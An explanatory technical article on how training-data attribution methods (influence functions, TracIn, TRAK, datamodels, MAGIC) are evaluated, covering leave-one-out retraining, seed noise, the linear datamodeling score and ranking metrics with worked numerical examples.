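# Benchmarks and metrics for judging training-data attribution methods

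## What attribution scores claim and how a claim can be checked

A training-data attribution method takes a trained model, one of its outputs and the training set, and gives each training example a score for how much it contributed to that output. Engineers use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, choose what to train on and debug mistakes, and some researchers propose using them to set payments to data owners. The oldest attribution tool, the influence function, comes from robust statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017, according to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

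Training combines the effects of thousands or billions of examples into one set of parameters without recording how much each example contributed. Because there are no correct scores to look up, anyone testing an attribution method must first decide what its scores should agree with.

### One photograph and its scores

Suppose a classifier has been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset whose training set has 50,000 small labelled photographs in ten classes. Given a new photograph of a dog, it assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9. The new photograph and its correct label together are the query.

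An attribution method explains a single number computed from the model, such as its loss on the query. The function that computes this number is called the model output function. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) used the margin, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. Unlike the probability, the margin still changes substantially when the model is nearly certain. It is 2.20 at p = 0.9, 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 6.9 at p = 0.999.

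An attribution method then assigns a score to each of the 50,000 training photographs. Park and colleagues first define the score as an indication of an example's "importance" to the output, which leaves unclear what would make a score wrong. A score can be checked against the counterfactual, which is what the model would have output had it trained on different data. If retraining without one training photograph, a similar dog on similar grass, lowers p to 0.89 and the margin by 0.11 to 2.09, then that photograph helped the answer, and a method that marked it as harmful was wrong. The change from removing one example and retraining is the leave-one-out (LOO) effect. Its sign depends on the order of subtraction and on which output is measured. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, subtract the output with the example from the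 output without it, so the helpful dog gets a negative number if the output is the margin and a positive one if it is the loss.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) generalizes this idea by giving every training example a weight that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 treats the example normally, and a weight of 0 leaves it out. The output on the dog photograph is then a function f(w) of 50,000 weights, and deleting any set of examples means setting their weights to 0. Computing f(w) exactly takes a training run, so an attribution method approximates f with less computation.

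Most of these stand-ins are additive, meaning that a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Some methods assume additivity outright, while influence functions are additive because they use a linear approximation of f. Additivity can fail badly when the training set contains duplicates. If it holds two copies of the helpful dog, removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both may cause the full 0.11 change. Each copy's LOO score is then accurate and near zero, but the sum of the two scores is a wrong prediction of the effect of removing both.

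### How methods arrive at a score

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) sorts the information that attribution methods use into gradients, the model's internal states and surface similarity. Gradients have received most of the attention.

An influence function estimates how the output would shift if one example's weight changed very slightly. For a training example z and a query q the estimate is

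∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which gives the direction in which z pushes the parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse turns that push into a shift of the best-fitting parameters. The gradient ∇f(q) turns the shift into a change in the output. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the predicted change on removing z. The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which is rarely true for neural networks. The Hessian is also very large, with a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) reduces this problem by treating each layer separately, approximating the layer's block of the Hessian as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, and correcting the eigenvalues of the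 result.

TracIn drops the Hessian and scores a training example by how similar its gradient is to the query's. At several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), it takes the dot product of the two gradients, multiplies it by the learning rate, and adds up the results. If the gradients point the same way, a training step on one example also lowers the loss on the other.

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. It compresses the gradients with a random projection, then applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients. It then averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and shrinks the scores towards zero, which sets the small ones to exactly zero.

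An attribution method can't distinguish an example seen early in training from one seen late unless it looks at the training run itself. Differentiating back through every update would do this, but it would require storing every intermediate state. SOURCE, a method from Bae and colleagues, divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each; their experiments used six checkpoints. MAGIC computes the exact derivative through the whole run, provided that training is smooth enough for small changes in the examples' weights to have predictable effects. Its prediction for fully deleting an example is still approximate, because it extrapolates linearly from weight 1 to weight 0.

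Other methods retrain instead of differentiating. Datamodels are built by training many models on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples each subset contained. The regression coefficients are the scores. Park and colleagues estimate that this takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of models, and they regard the result as an "oracle" for the kind of prediction they test. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the difference an example makes when it joins each possible subset of the others. Computing it exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs for n examples, which is more than a million for n = 20. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe it as the exact solution in principle. That is disputable, because the Shapley value is meant to divide credit fairly, and the helpful dog's share need not equal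 the drop in margin from deleting that photograph alone.

Two baselines use no gradients. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on the training example with those on the query. BM25, a text-search formula, counts the words that a training passage shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, as *FASTTRACK* (2024) explains. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it returns the same ranking whichever model produced the answer. A passage that contradicts an answer can also share as many words with it as one that supports it. Still, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites benchmarks on which BM25 beats gradient methods and others on which it does worse.

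### What a tester can hold the scores against

A tester can compare scores with the outputs of retrained models, with examples whose role is already known, or with success at some task.

Retraining tests the counterfactual directly. The tester deletes some photographs, trains the model again, measures the margin on the dog, and compares the change with the one the scores predicted. The deletion may cover one example, a random half of the training set, or the examples a method ranked highest. Because retraining takes so much compute, some developers compare their scores with a reference that takes less. Deng and colleagues note that the papers behind FastIF and DataInf, two fast versions of the influence function, used a more careful calculation of the influence function as the reference. A close match shows that the shortcut is a good approximation, but not whether the influence function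 predicts the effect of retraining.

Planting examples needs only one training run. The tester might add ten documents stating an invented fact to a language model's training data, or put a small sticker on some dog photographs and label them "ship". The tester then checks whether a method ranks the planted examples near the top when the model repeats the fact or calls a stickered dog a ship. Benchmarks that label existing passages as sources of real facts work the same way, and both kinds of source are called ground-truth proponents. These tests assume that the examples containing a fact are the ones that most influenced the model's output, which may not hold. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data that train on synthetic tasks of recorded origin, notes that two tasks with identical provenance can have very different effects on training. *Scalable Influence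 and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) notes that the passages that state a fact are not necessarily those that most influence the model to produce it. A method that ranks a planted document low may therefore have missed it, or may have correctly found that the model learned the fact mostly from the other nine.

Finally, a tester can use the scores for a practical task, such as finding mislabelled photographs or choosing training data for a better model. Success is useful in itself, but it is only indirect evidence about attribution. Park and colleagues worry that results may depend too much on the particulars of the task, and Bae and colleagues doubt that better counterfactual prediction will always improve performance on such tasks. Conversely, a method could find mislabelled photographs simply by flagging odd-looking ones, without estimating how each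 affected the model's answer on the dog.

Schoenegger and Roth compare attribution methods directly with one another. Such comparisons can show how the methods relate but not that any of them is right, because methods that share an approximation also share its errors.

Looking at a method's top-ranked training examples can serve as a sanity check, but it cannot reliably show that the method's scores are correct. For the dog query, the ten top-ranked photographs might all show dogs on grass. Park and colleagues call this kind of check "subjective and unreliable" because two pictures can look alike without one having much effect on the model's answer on the other. A search for similar pictures would pass the same inspection without using the classifier. In their experiments, methods based on representation similarity or gradient agreement often produced examples that looked right but could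 not usefully predict the outputs of retrained networks. The same caution applies to the examples in the *TRAK* paper, where the top-ranked training images resemble the query and mostly share its class. The stronger support for TRAK comes from its retraining tests.

### Putting a number on agreement

Tests that involve retraining usually use the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). For example, a training set might contain only four photographs, A, B, C and D, with scores of 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4 for the dog query. A tester trains a model on each of four different pairs and records the margin each time.

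| Training pair | Sum of scores | Rank by scores | Margin after retraining | Rank by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 |
| A, D | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| B, D | −0.1 | 4 | 0.7 | 4 |

With no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks in a row and m is the number of rows. Here Σd² = 2 and m = 4, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), the most common retraining benchmark, averages such correlations over many queries, using far more subsets for each.

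This correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at 0.8, although the predictions are then absurd as margins. Deng and colleagues list this insensitivity to scale among the measure's limits. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves, but the multiplication does not change it either. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted against true losses, they could use MAGIC's predictions unchanged but had to rescale those of the older methods. Scale matters for predicting how much an output will change, but hardly at all for finding which deletion would change it most.

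Tests with known sources use measures developed for search engines. Suppose a query has three known sources and a method ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 7th in the whole training set. Recall@N is the share of known sources that appear in the top N. With N set to the number of known sources, here 3, it is 2/3. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first known source, here 1/2. If two other queries have their first known source at positions 1 and 10, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over the three queries is (0.5 + 1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. MRR ignores every source after the first, so a method that ranks one source near the top and the rest far down can still score well.

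The two measures can therefore rank methods differently, as they do in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models. One of its tests uses 285 facts with ten supporting examples each, hidden among 5,000 irrelevant ones. Recall@50 is the share of the ten that appear in the top 50. On a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, EK-FAC scored higher than representation similarity on Recall@50 (0.132 to 0.120) but lower on MRR (0.197 to 0.231). BM25 scored far higher than both, with a Recall@50 of 0.780 and an MRR of 0.680.

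Reported scores also depend on how each paper defines its metric and which candidates it ranks. Chang and colleagues define recall@10 as the share of facts with at least one supporting passage in the top ten, so a query with sources at positions 2, 3 and 7 scores 1. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) ranks all the true sources of a fact against a small sample of distractors, because scoring every training sentence would have taken too much compute. The first true source tends to rank higher when there are fewer competitors, so an MRR from this test is not comparable with one from a search of the full training set.

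### The output changes even when the data do not

If we retrain the dog classifier on the same 50,000 photographs, the margin will probably not be 2.20 again, because training starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order. A retraining seed is one setting of that randomness. Three seeds might give margins of 2.2, 1.6 and 2.5. These differences are much larger than a true effect of 0.11, so we could learn almost nothing about that effect by comparing one run with the helpful dog to one without it.

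*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) writes the output of one run as the expected output for that training subset plus noise from the seed. The usual target of a test is the expected output, which testers approximate by averaging several runs. Park and colleagues trained five models on each subset, and Bae and colleagues trained between five and a hundred. Too few runs leave noise in the target, which tends to pull a method's measured correlation towards zero even if its scores are good. The scores are also noisy because they depend on which trained model supplied the gradients and, in TRAK, on the random projection. Developers therefore often average scores over several models.

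Ilyas and Engstrom split a method's squared prediction error into a part that better attribution could remove and a part that comes from the seed alone, which no function of the data can predict. A method that predicts the average over seeds therefore describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but someone investigating a mistake by one deployed classifier wants to know about that classifier. Ilyas and Engstrom propose fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the output depends only on the training weights, and then predicting how that particular model would have turned out on different data. They add that repeating a near-perfect single-model method over seeds would also give a near-perfect method for the average. The reverse does not hold, because an average over seeds cannot recover what happened in any one of them.

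## Leave-one-out retraining, from linear models to deep networks

An influence function estimates the LOO effect, so the most direct test of it is to delete one training example, retrain, and see what happens to the query. For the dog photograph and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tester would:

1. train the classifier on all the images and record its loss on the dog;
2. choose some training images and compute the change in loss that the attribution method predicts for deleting each one;
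3. delete one of the chosen images, retrain, and subtract the old loss from the new one;
4. restore that image, delete the next, and continue until every chosen image has a measured change;
5. correlate the predicted changes with the measured ones.

For an influence function, the prediction in step 2 is the earlier estimate divided by the number of training examples, n, with the loss on the query as the output. A positive value means the image is helpful.

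Some of the tester's choices affect the result. The deleted images can be a random sample or the ones with the largest predicted effects. Retraining can start from random parameters (a cold start) or from the finished model's parameters (a warm start). A warm start takes far fewer steps.

### Models with a single best fit

The influence function works best when training has exactly one solution. Suppose we fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimizing the average of ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 4. Deleting the 10 moves it to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The gradient of the deleted point's loss is 4 − 10 = −6 and the second derivative is 1, so the influence function predicts a change of −6/5 = −1.2. The prediction is too small because it divides by five points instead of the four that remain. For every point, the predicted change is four fifths of the true change, so the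 correlation between the two is exactly 1. With 50,000 points, the predictions would be too small by one part in 50,000.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters also has a single best fit. Retraining reaches it from any starting point, so cold and warm starts give the same result and the seed adds no noise. Koh and Liang (2017) tested this case first in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using a model with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They took one misclassified test digit, selected the 500 training digits with the largest predicted influence on it, and retrained without each in turn. In their plot of predicted against measured changes in loss, the points lay close to the diagonal, though they gave no correlation coefficient.

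Koh and Liang then tried a small convolutional network, which breaks the assumptions behind the formula. It had 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite, meaning that the loss did not curve upward in every direction around the trained parameters. They therefore added a small constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal. They removed each of the 100 most influential digits in turn and retrained for 30,000 steps, starting from the trained parameters. The Pearson correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.86.

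A third test used a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a corner where it has no second derivative. Influence functions computed on that loss considerably overestimated the effects of deleting training points. When Koh and Liang rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, the correlation between predicted and true changes reached 0.95.

The 0.86 was encouraging, but it came from a tiny network and from the 100 examples with the largest predicted effects. Those effects are the easiest to detect, so the result is little evidence about the remaining thousands of examples.

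### Deeper and wider networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far this success extended. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because the networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. On a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and the results of warm-start retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening the network to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The curvature of the loss grew with depth, which may explain part of the decline, because influence functions extrapolate in a straight line and are less accurate when the curvature is high.

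Basu and colleagues used the same kind of small convolutional network as Koh and Liang and reproduced the good agreement on the 100 most influential digits. Agreement dropped sharply for 100 digits from around the 30th percentile of the influence scores. It also varied with the test image. Even for the most influential digits, Spearman correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

For larger networks they retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images, for one test image with the highest loss and one with a middling loss. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

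| Network | MNIST, highest-loss query | MNIST, middling query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, middling query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each entry comes from one query and 40 deletions. A correlation from 40 points has a standard error of roughly 0.16 when the true value is near zero, so most differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. The drop from the small CNN to ResNet50 is too large to dismiss. Weight decay also helped less reliably than it did on Iris. On the highest-loss query, VGG13 on CIFAR-10 scored 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it.

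Basu and colleagues' last experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. The correlations were below 0.15 for two random test images. As a control, they continued training on all the images for the two extra epochs that each retraining had used. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other, so two more epochs of ordinary training could change the output more than deleting one image in 1.2 million. A shift that was identical in every retraining run would not affect the correlation, but the shift varies with the random order of the data. At this scale, a low correlation could mean that the influence function is wrong, that the measured changes are mostly noise, or both. Basu and colleagues suggested deleting groups of examples instead.

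### Doubts about the test itself

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiments 50 times per configuration. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation and attributed the earlier trend to a lack of repetition. However, they did not replicate the setup exactly, since they retrained only the last layer, and a non-significant result does not prove that size has no effect. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation did fall sharply as networks grew, which agrees with Basu and colleagues.

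Epifano and colleagues also objected to the way the test measures success, showing two cases with an absolute Spearman correlation of about 0.85. In one, the predicted changes followed the true ones apart from scale, and in the other they differed greatly. They questioned warm starts as well. On Iris the loss on the test example settled smoothly during retraining, but on MNIST it fluctuated, which suggests that the model had left the minimum around which the influence function makes its approximation. Basu and colleagues had found that warm and cold starts gave similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues pointed out that nobody had established this for large datasets. They concluded that the flawed test gives no evidence against influence functions, though by the same reasoning it also gives little evidence for them.

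Deleting one of n training examples changes its weight in the average loss by 1/n, which is about 0.0067 on Iris and 0.000017 on MNIST. The random variation between training runs does not shrink in the same way as n grows.

Some illustrative numbers show what this does to the test. Suppose that deleting one photograph lowers the dog's margin by 0.001 on average, and that the margin varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. A tester trains m models with the photograph and m without it, and compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/m). For the effect to equal two standard errors, we need

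0.001 = 2 × 0.5 × √(2/m), so m = 2,000,000.

That is two million training runs with the photograph and two million without it. The runs on the full dataset can be reused for other photographs, but each new photograph needs another two million runs without it.

With one run per deletion, a good method is indistinguishable from a useless one. If the true effects of the chosen photographs have a standard deviation of 0.001 and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.5, a method that predicted every true effect perfectly would have an expected Pearson correlation of only about 0.002 with the measurements.

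Pairing the runs can cancel some of the noise. The models with and without the photograph start from the same parameters and process the data in the same order. If their margins have a correlation of 0.99 across seeds, the number of runs needed falls a hundredfold, to 20,000 per arm. Pairing helps less if the two runs diverge after the deletion, and small differences often grow during the training of deep networks.

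### What influence functions approximate instead

Noise is not the only reason for poor agreement. Two years before the paper that introduced SOURCE, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence functions and cold-start retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because a neural network has many good solutions. A network retrained from scratch ends up at a different one, while the influence function describes the neighbourhood of the existing solution.
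- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- The non-convergence gap appears when training stops early. Further training then changes the model even if nobody deletes anything, as in the ImageNet control.
- The linearization error comes from replacing a curved response to the deletion with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from computing the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

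Bae and colleagues regard only the linearization and solver terms as errors. They see the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps as differences between two questions about the data. They therefore defined the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which builds these gaps in. The PBRF is the model we would get by starting from the trained one and raising its loss on the deleted example, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

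Let θˢ be the trained parameters and h(θ, x) the network's prediction for input x. To remove the example (x, t), the PBRF takes the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(h(θ, x), t) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

with ε = 1/n. The sum runs over the training set, λ is the damping strength, and Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = L(y, tᵢ) − L(yˢ, tᵢ) − ∇L(yˢ, tᵢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

This divergence measures how far a new prediction y has moved from the old prediction yˢ. For the squared error ½(y − t)², it reduces to ½(y − yˢ)², which doesn't depend on the true label t. The first term therefore penalizes changes to the model's original predictions, whether or not they were right. The second term raises the loss on the deleted example, and the third keeps the parameters near θˢ. If ε is 0, θˢ is already the minimum, even if the original training had not converged, so any movement away from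 θˢ comes from the deletion and not from extra training.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared influence estimates with cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. Each cold start reused the original model's initial parameters. On MNIST, the Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
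| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, two unrelated lists of numbers would correlate beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, so the exact retraining figures are not worth interpreting. The contrast with the PBRF column is much clearer. The warm-start figure for LeNet is also lower than the 0.51 that Basu and colleagues reported on the highest-loss query, perhaps partly because they deleted the most influential images and Bae and colleagues deleted random ones. Across tasks from regression to language modeling with a two-layer transformer, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. Non-convergence contributed the most on the language model.

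### Is leave-one-out retraining still the gold standard?

Bae and colleagues proposed the PBRF as an alternative gold standard. It is useful for improving the algorithm because it is well defined, easier to compute than full retraining, and free of the effects of extra training. A developer checking whether a faster Hessian approximation has introduced errors can learn more from the PBRF than from a noisy retraining experiment.

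However, the definition of the PBRF includes the same damping and restriction to the neighbourhood of the trained model as influence functions. Close agreement therefore shows that the linearization and the solver work well, but not that the method predicts what a model trained without the example would have done. Bae and colleagues answer that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require that prediction. This is reasonable for data cleaning, but less convincing for a data owner who wants to know whether a model trained without their document would have produced the same answer.

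The LOO effect therefore remains the right target for questions about what would happen with a different training set, even though single retraining runs measure it badly. A low correlation with those runs is weak evidence against a method unless the tester has shown that the measured effects are repeatable. The 2020 and 2022 correlations were reported without this check, and the ImageNet control gives reason to doubt that the effects are repeatable.

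### Fidelity to retraining since 2025

The studies above tested standard influence functions on image classifiers and other small models. More recent work has improved both the measurements and the methods.

Ilyas and Engstrom proposed removing the randomness by fixing the initial parameters and the data order. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) does this in its checks by resuming each retraining run from a stored optimizer state with the data in the original order. The measured change is then the quantity that the scores predict, and the illustrative two million runs are no longer necessary. However, the result describes only one particular training run.

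The alternative is to average over seeds, as *LoRIF* (2026) does on the language model GPT2-small. For each of 50 seeds, *LoRIF* trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initial parameters, data order and batches. *LoRIF* picked the 50 examples at random before computing any scores, which avoids the favourable selection in Koh and Liang's test.

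Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined methods that follow the training run step by step. Their ground truth is trajectory-specific leave-one-out. They repeat the recorded run exactly, except that they omit one example from the update at step t*, and measure the change in the final loss. Suppose the run has T steps with learning rate ηₜ at step t, and Hₜ is the Hessian on that step's batch. The standard estimate for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is

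η_{t*} ∇L(θ_T, q)ᵀ [∏ (I − ηₜHₜ)] ∇L(θ_{t*}, z),

where the product covers the steps after t*. Omitting the example displaces the parameters by the learning rate times its gradient. Each later step multiplies the displacement by I − ηₜHₜ, and the query's gradient converts what is left into a change in loss.

Most large models, however, are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's update separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that also tracks how a deletion changes those averages, which takes about three times the memory and computation. At a learning rate of 0.0001, this version raised the Spearman correlation with retraining from 0.372 to 0.734 on GPT-2 and from 0.122 to 0.511 on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST.

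Even with the correction, predictions were less accurate at higher learning rates. The same network scored 0.090 at a learning rate of 0.001, against 0.791 at 0.00001. On Llama 3.2-1B, a billion-parameter language model, the correlation rose from 0.276 to 0.665 as the learning rate fell from 0.000006 to 0.0000005. Larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps, so predictions were most accurate for examples that appeared near the end of training.

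These figures come from short runs of fewer than 100 steps for the MNIST networks and 64 steps for Llama (512 examples in batches of eight). The correlations were also highest at very low learning rates, where the model changed least. When training passes over the data several times, omitting an example from one update still leaves it in the other passes. The results show that much of the apparent failure of these methods came from using the wrong optimizer's formula, but they don't show that the methods would be as accurate for a full pretraining run.

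Full LOO tests remain impractical for large language models because they need one retraining per training example, as *Under the Influence* (2026) points out. Most testers have instead moved to removing groups, as Basu and colleagues suggested, because group effects are larger and easier to separate from noise. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) uses expected leave-some-out retraining, which deletes random groups and averages several retrained models for each group. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces thousands of single deletions with the LDS, which tests the scores of every example at once using one set of models trained on random subsets.

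## The linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-10

Each retraining run in the original linear datamodeling score (LDS) leaves out a random half of the training set, which changes the dog's margin far more than removing one photograph does. The score is named after datamodels, the retraining method that Park and colleagues treat as an oracle.

### Predicting a network from a list of its training images

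Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated training as a black box. The input is a list of the photographs in the training set, and the output is the trained network's margin on one query. To learn how the output depends on the input, they:

1. drew random subsets of the CIFAR-10 training set, each with half of the 50,000 images (a subset fraction, α, of 0.5);
2. trained a small image classifier, a ResNet-9, from scratch on each subset;
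3. recorded every network's margin on every test image;
4. fitted a separate linear regression for each test image, predicting the margin from the list of images in the subset.

The 300,000 networks for α = 0.5 each took 17 seconds to train on one A100 GPU. A machine with eight of these GPUs could train 40,000 a day, so the whole set would take one machine about a week. The same networks were used for all 10,000 test images.

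The list for a subset S is a vector **1**_S with 50,000 entries, one for each training image, equal to 1 if the image is in S and 0 if it is not. The datamodel predicts θ·**1**_S + θ₀. Here θ holds one weight per training image, and these weights are the attribution scores. The fit minimizes

(1/m) Σⱼ (θ·**1**_Sⱼ + θ₀ − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|,

where m is the number of networks and f(Sⱼ) is the margin of the network trained on subset Sⱼ. The λ term pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on only some of the training images. Without it, a regression on all 300,000 networks predicted new margins less accurately than one on 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ.

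Ilyas and colleagues defined the margin as the network's raw score (logit) for the correct class minus its highest logit for any other class, which is close to the log(p/(1 − p)) used in the *TRAK* paper. They chose the margin over recording only whether the answer was right because the latter would discard the network's confidence, and because least-squares regression is poorly suited to an output with only two values.

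*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* tested its datamodels by drawing new random halves of the training set, training 100 networks on each, and comparing their average margins with the predictions. The Pearson correlation was above 0.99, but it pools all the test images. An easy image has a high margin on almost any half of the data and a hard one has a low margin, and the constant θ₀ captures this difference without attributing anything to any training image. A plot of three random test images is better evidence because it shows that the linear relationship also holds within each image.

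Ilyas and colleagues then tested non-random removals, deleting between 10 and 1,280 training images chosen for their relation to the query, such as its nearest neighbours or the images with the largest datamodel weights. Predicted and true changes in the margin had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, again pooled over queries. They also used the weights to estimate data support, the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the network get a query wrong. They say they have very little justification for expecting a linear function to capture the training of a deep network, and they leave open why it works.

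A photograph's datamodel weight is approximately its average LOO effect for training sets of half the usual size. Apart from the shrinkage due to λ, the weight is approximately the difference in average margin between the networks that trained on the photograph and those that did not. Park and colleagues show that this difference is roughly the effect of adding the photograph to a random subset, averaged over many subsets.

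### How the score is computed

Datamodels use retrained networks to find the scores. Park and colleagues proposed using retrained networks to grade scores from any other method. They first convert the scores into predictions by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset:

g(z, Sⱼ) = Σ τ(z)ᵢ, summed over the examples i in Sⱼ,

where z is the query and τ(z)ᵢ is the score of training example i. The LDS of the method τ on that query is

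LDS(τ, z) = ρ({f(z; θ*(S₁)), …, f(z; θ*(S_m))}, {g(z, S₁), …, g(z, S_m)}),

where ρ is the Spearman correlation, θ*(Sⱼ) stands for the parameters after training on Sⱼ, and each of the m random subsets contains αn of the n training examples. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues used this protocol:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each with half of the training images.
2. Train five networks on each subset, 500 in total, and average the five margins on each query.
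3. For each of 2,000 test images, add up the method's scores over each subset.
4. For each test image, compute the Spearman correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 average margins.
5. Average the 2,000 correlations, and resample the subsets to get a 95% confidence interval.

Each training photograph is in about half of the subsets, so each of the 500 networks provides some evidence about every score. Anyone who keeps the networks' outputs can grade a new method without training more networks for the test.

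Suppose the training set has only six examples, and a method gives them scores of 3, 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −2 for some query. A tester retrains on five subsets of three examples and records the output each time:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank by sum | Output after retraining | Rank by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 4.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| {1, 4, 5} | 2.0 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 1.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
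| {2, 3, 6} | −0.5 | 4 | −0.4 | 5 |
| {4, 5, 6} | −3.0 | 5 | −0.2 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so Σd² = 4 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. The method's worst mistake was predicting an output for {4, 5, 6} that was 2.5 below the one for {2, 3, 6}, when retraining gave {4, 5, 6} a slightly higher output. This lowers the LDS by the same amount as the smaller mistake in the middle of the table, because both swap two neighbouring ranks.

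Because all the subsets are the same size, the LDS can't show whether a score has the right sign. Adding 5 to every score raises every sum by 15 and leaves the correlation at 0.8, even though example 6 now has a score of 3 instead of −2 and appears helpful. The LDS tests whether one example helps more than another, but it takes a different test, such as leave-one-out, to check whether either helps at all.

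### TRAK and its competitors in 2023

Park and colleagues reported these results on CIFAR-10, with times for a single A100 GPU:

| Method | Networks used to compute scores | Time (minutes) | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| Influence function | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |

TRAK scored higher than datamodels fitted to 5,000 networks and took less than a hundredth of the time. Datamodels can overtake TRAK when fitted to many more networks, so the ranking depends on the compute budget. TRAK also improves with more networks. In a separate experiment, its LDS was 0.355 with 100 independently trained networks and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs.

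The pattern was similar on other tasks. On QNLI, where a language model (BERT) judges whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK scored 0.416 with ten models and datamodels scored 0.344 with 20,000. On ImageNet, TRAK scored 0.188 with 100 models and datamodels scored 0.145 with 30,000. TracIn and influence functions stayed below 0.12 on both tasks.

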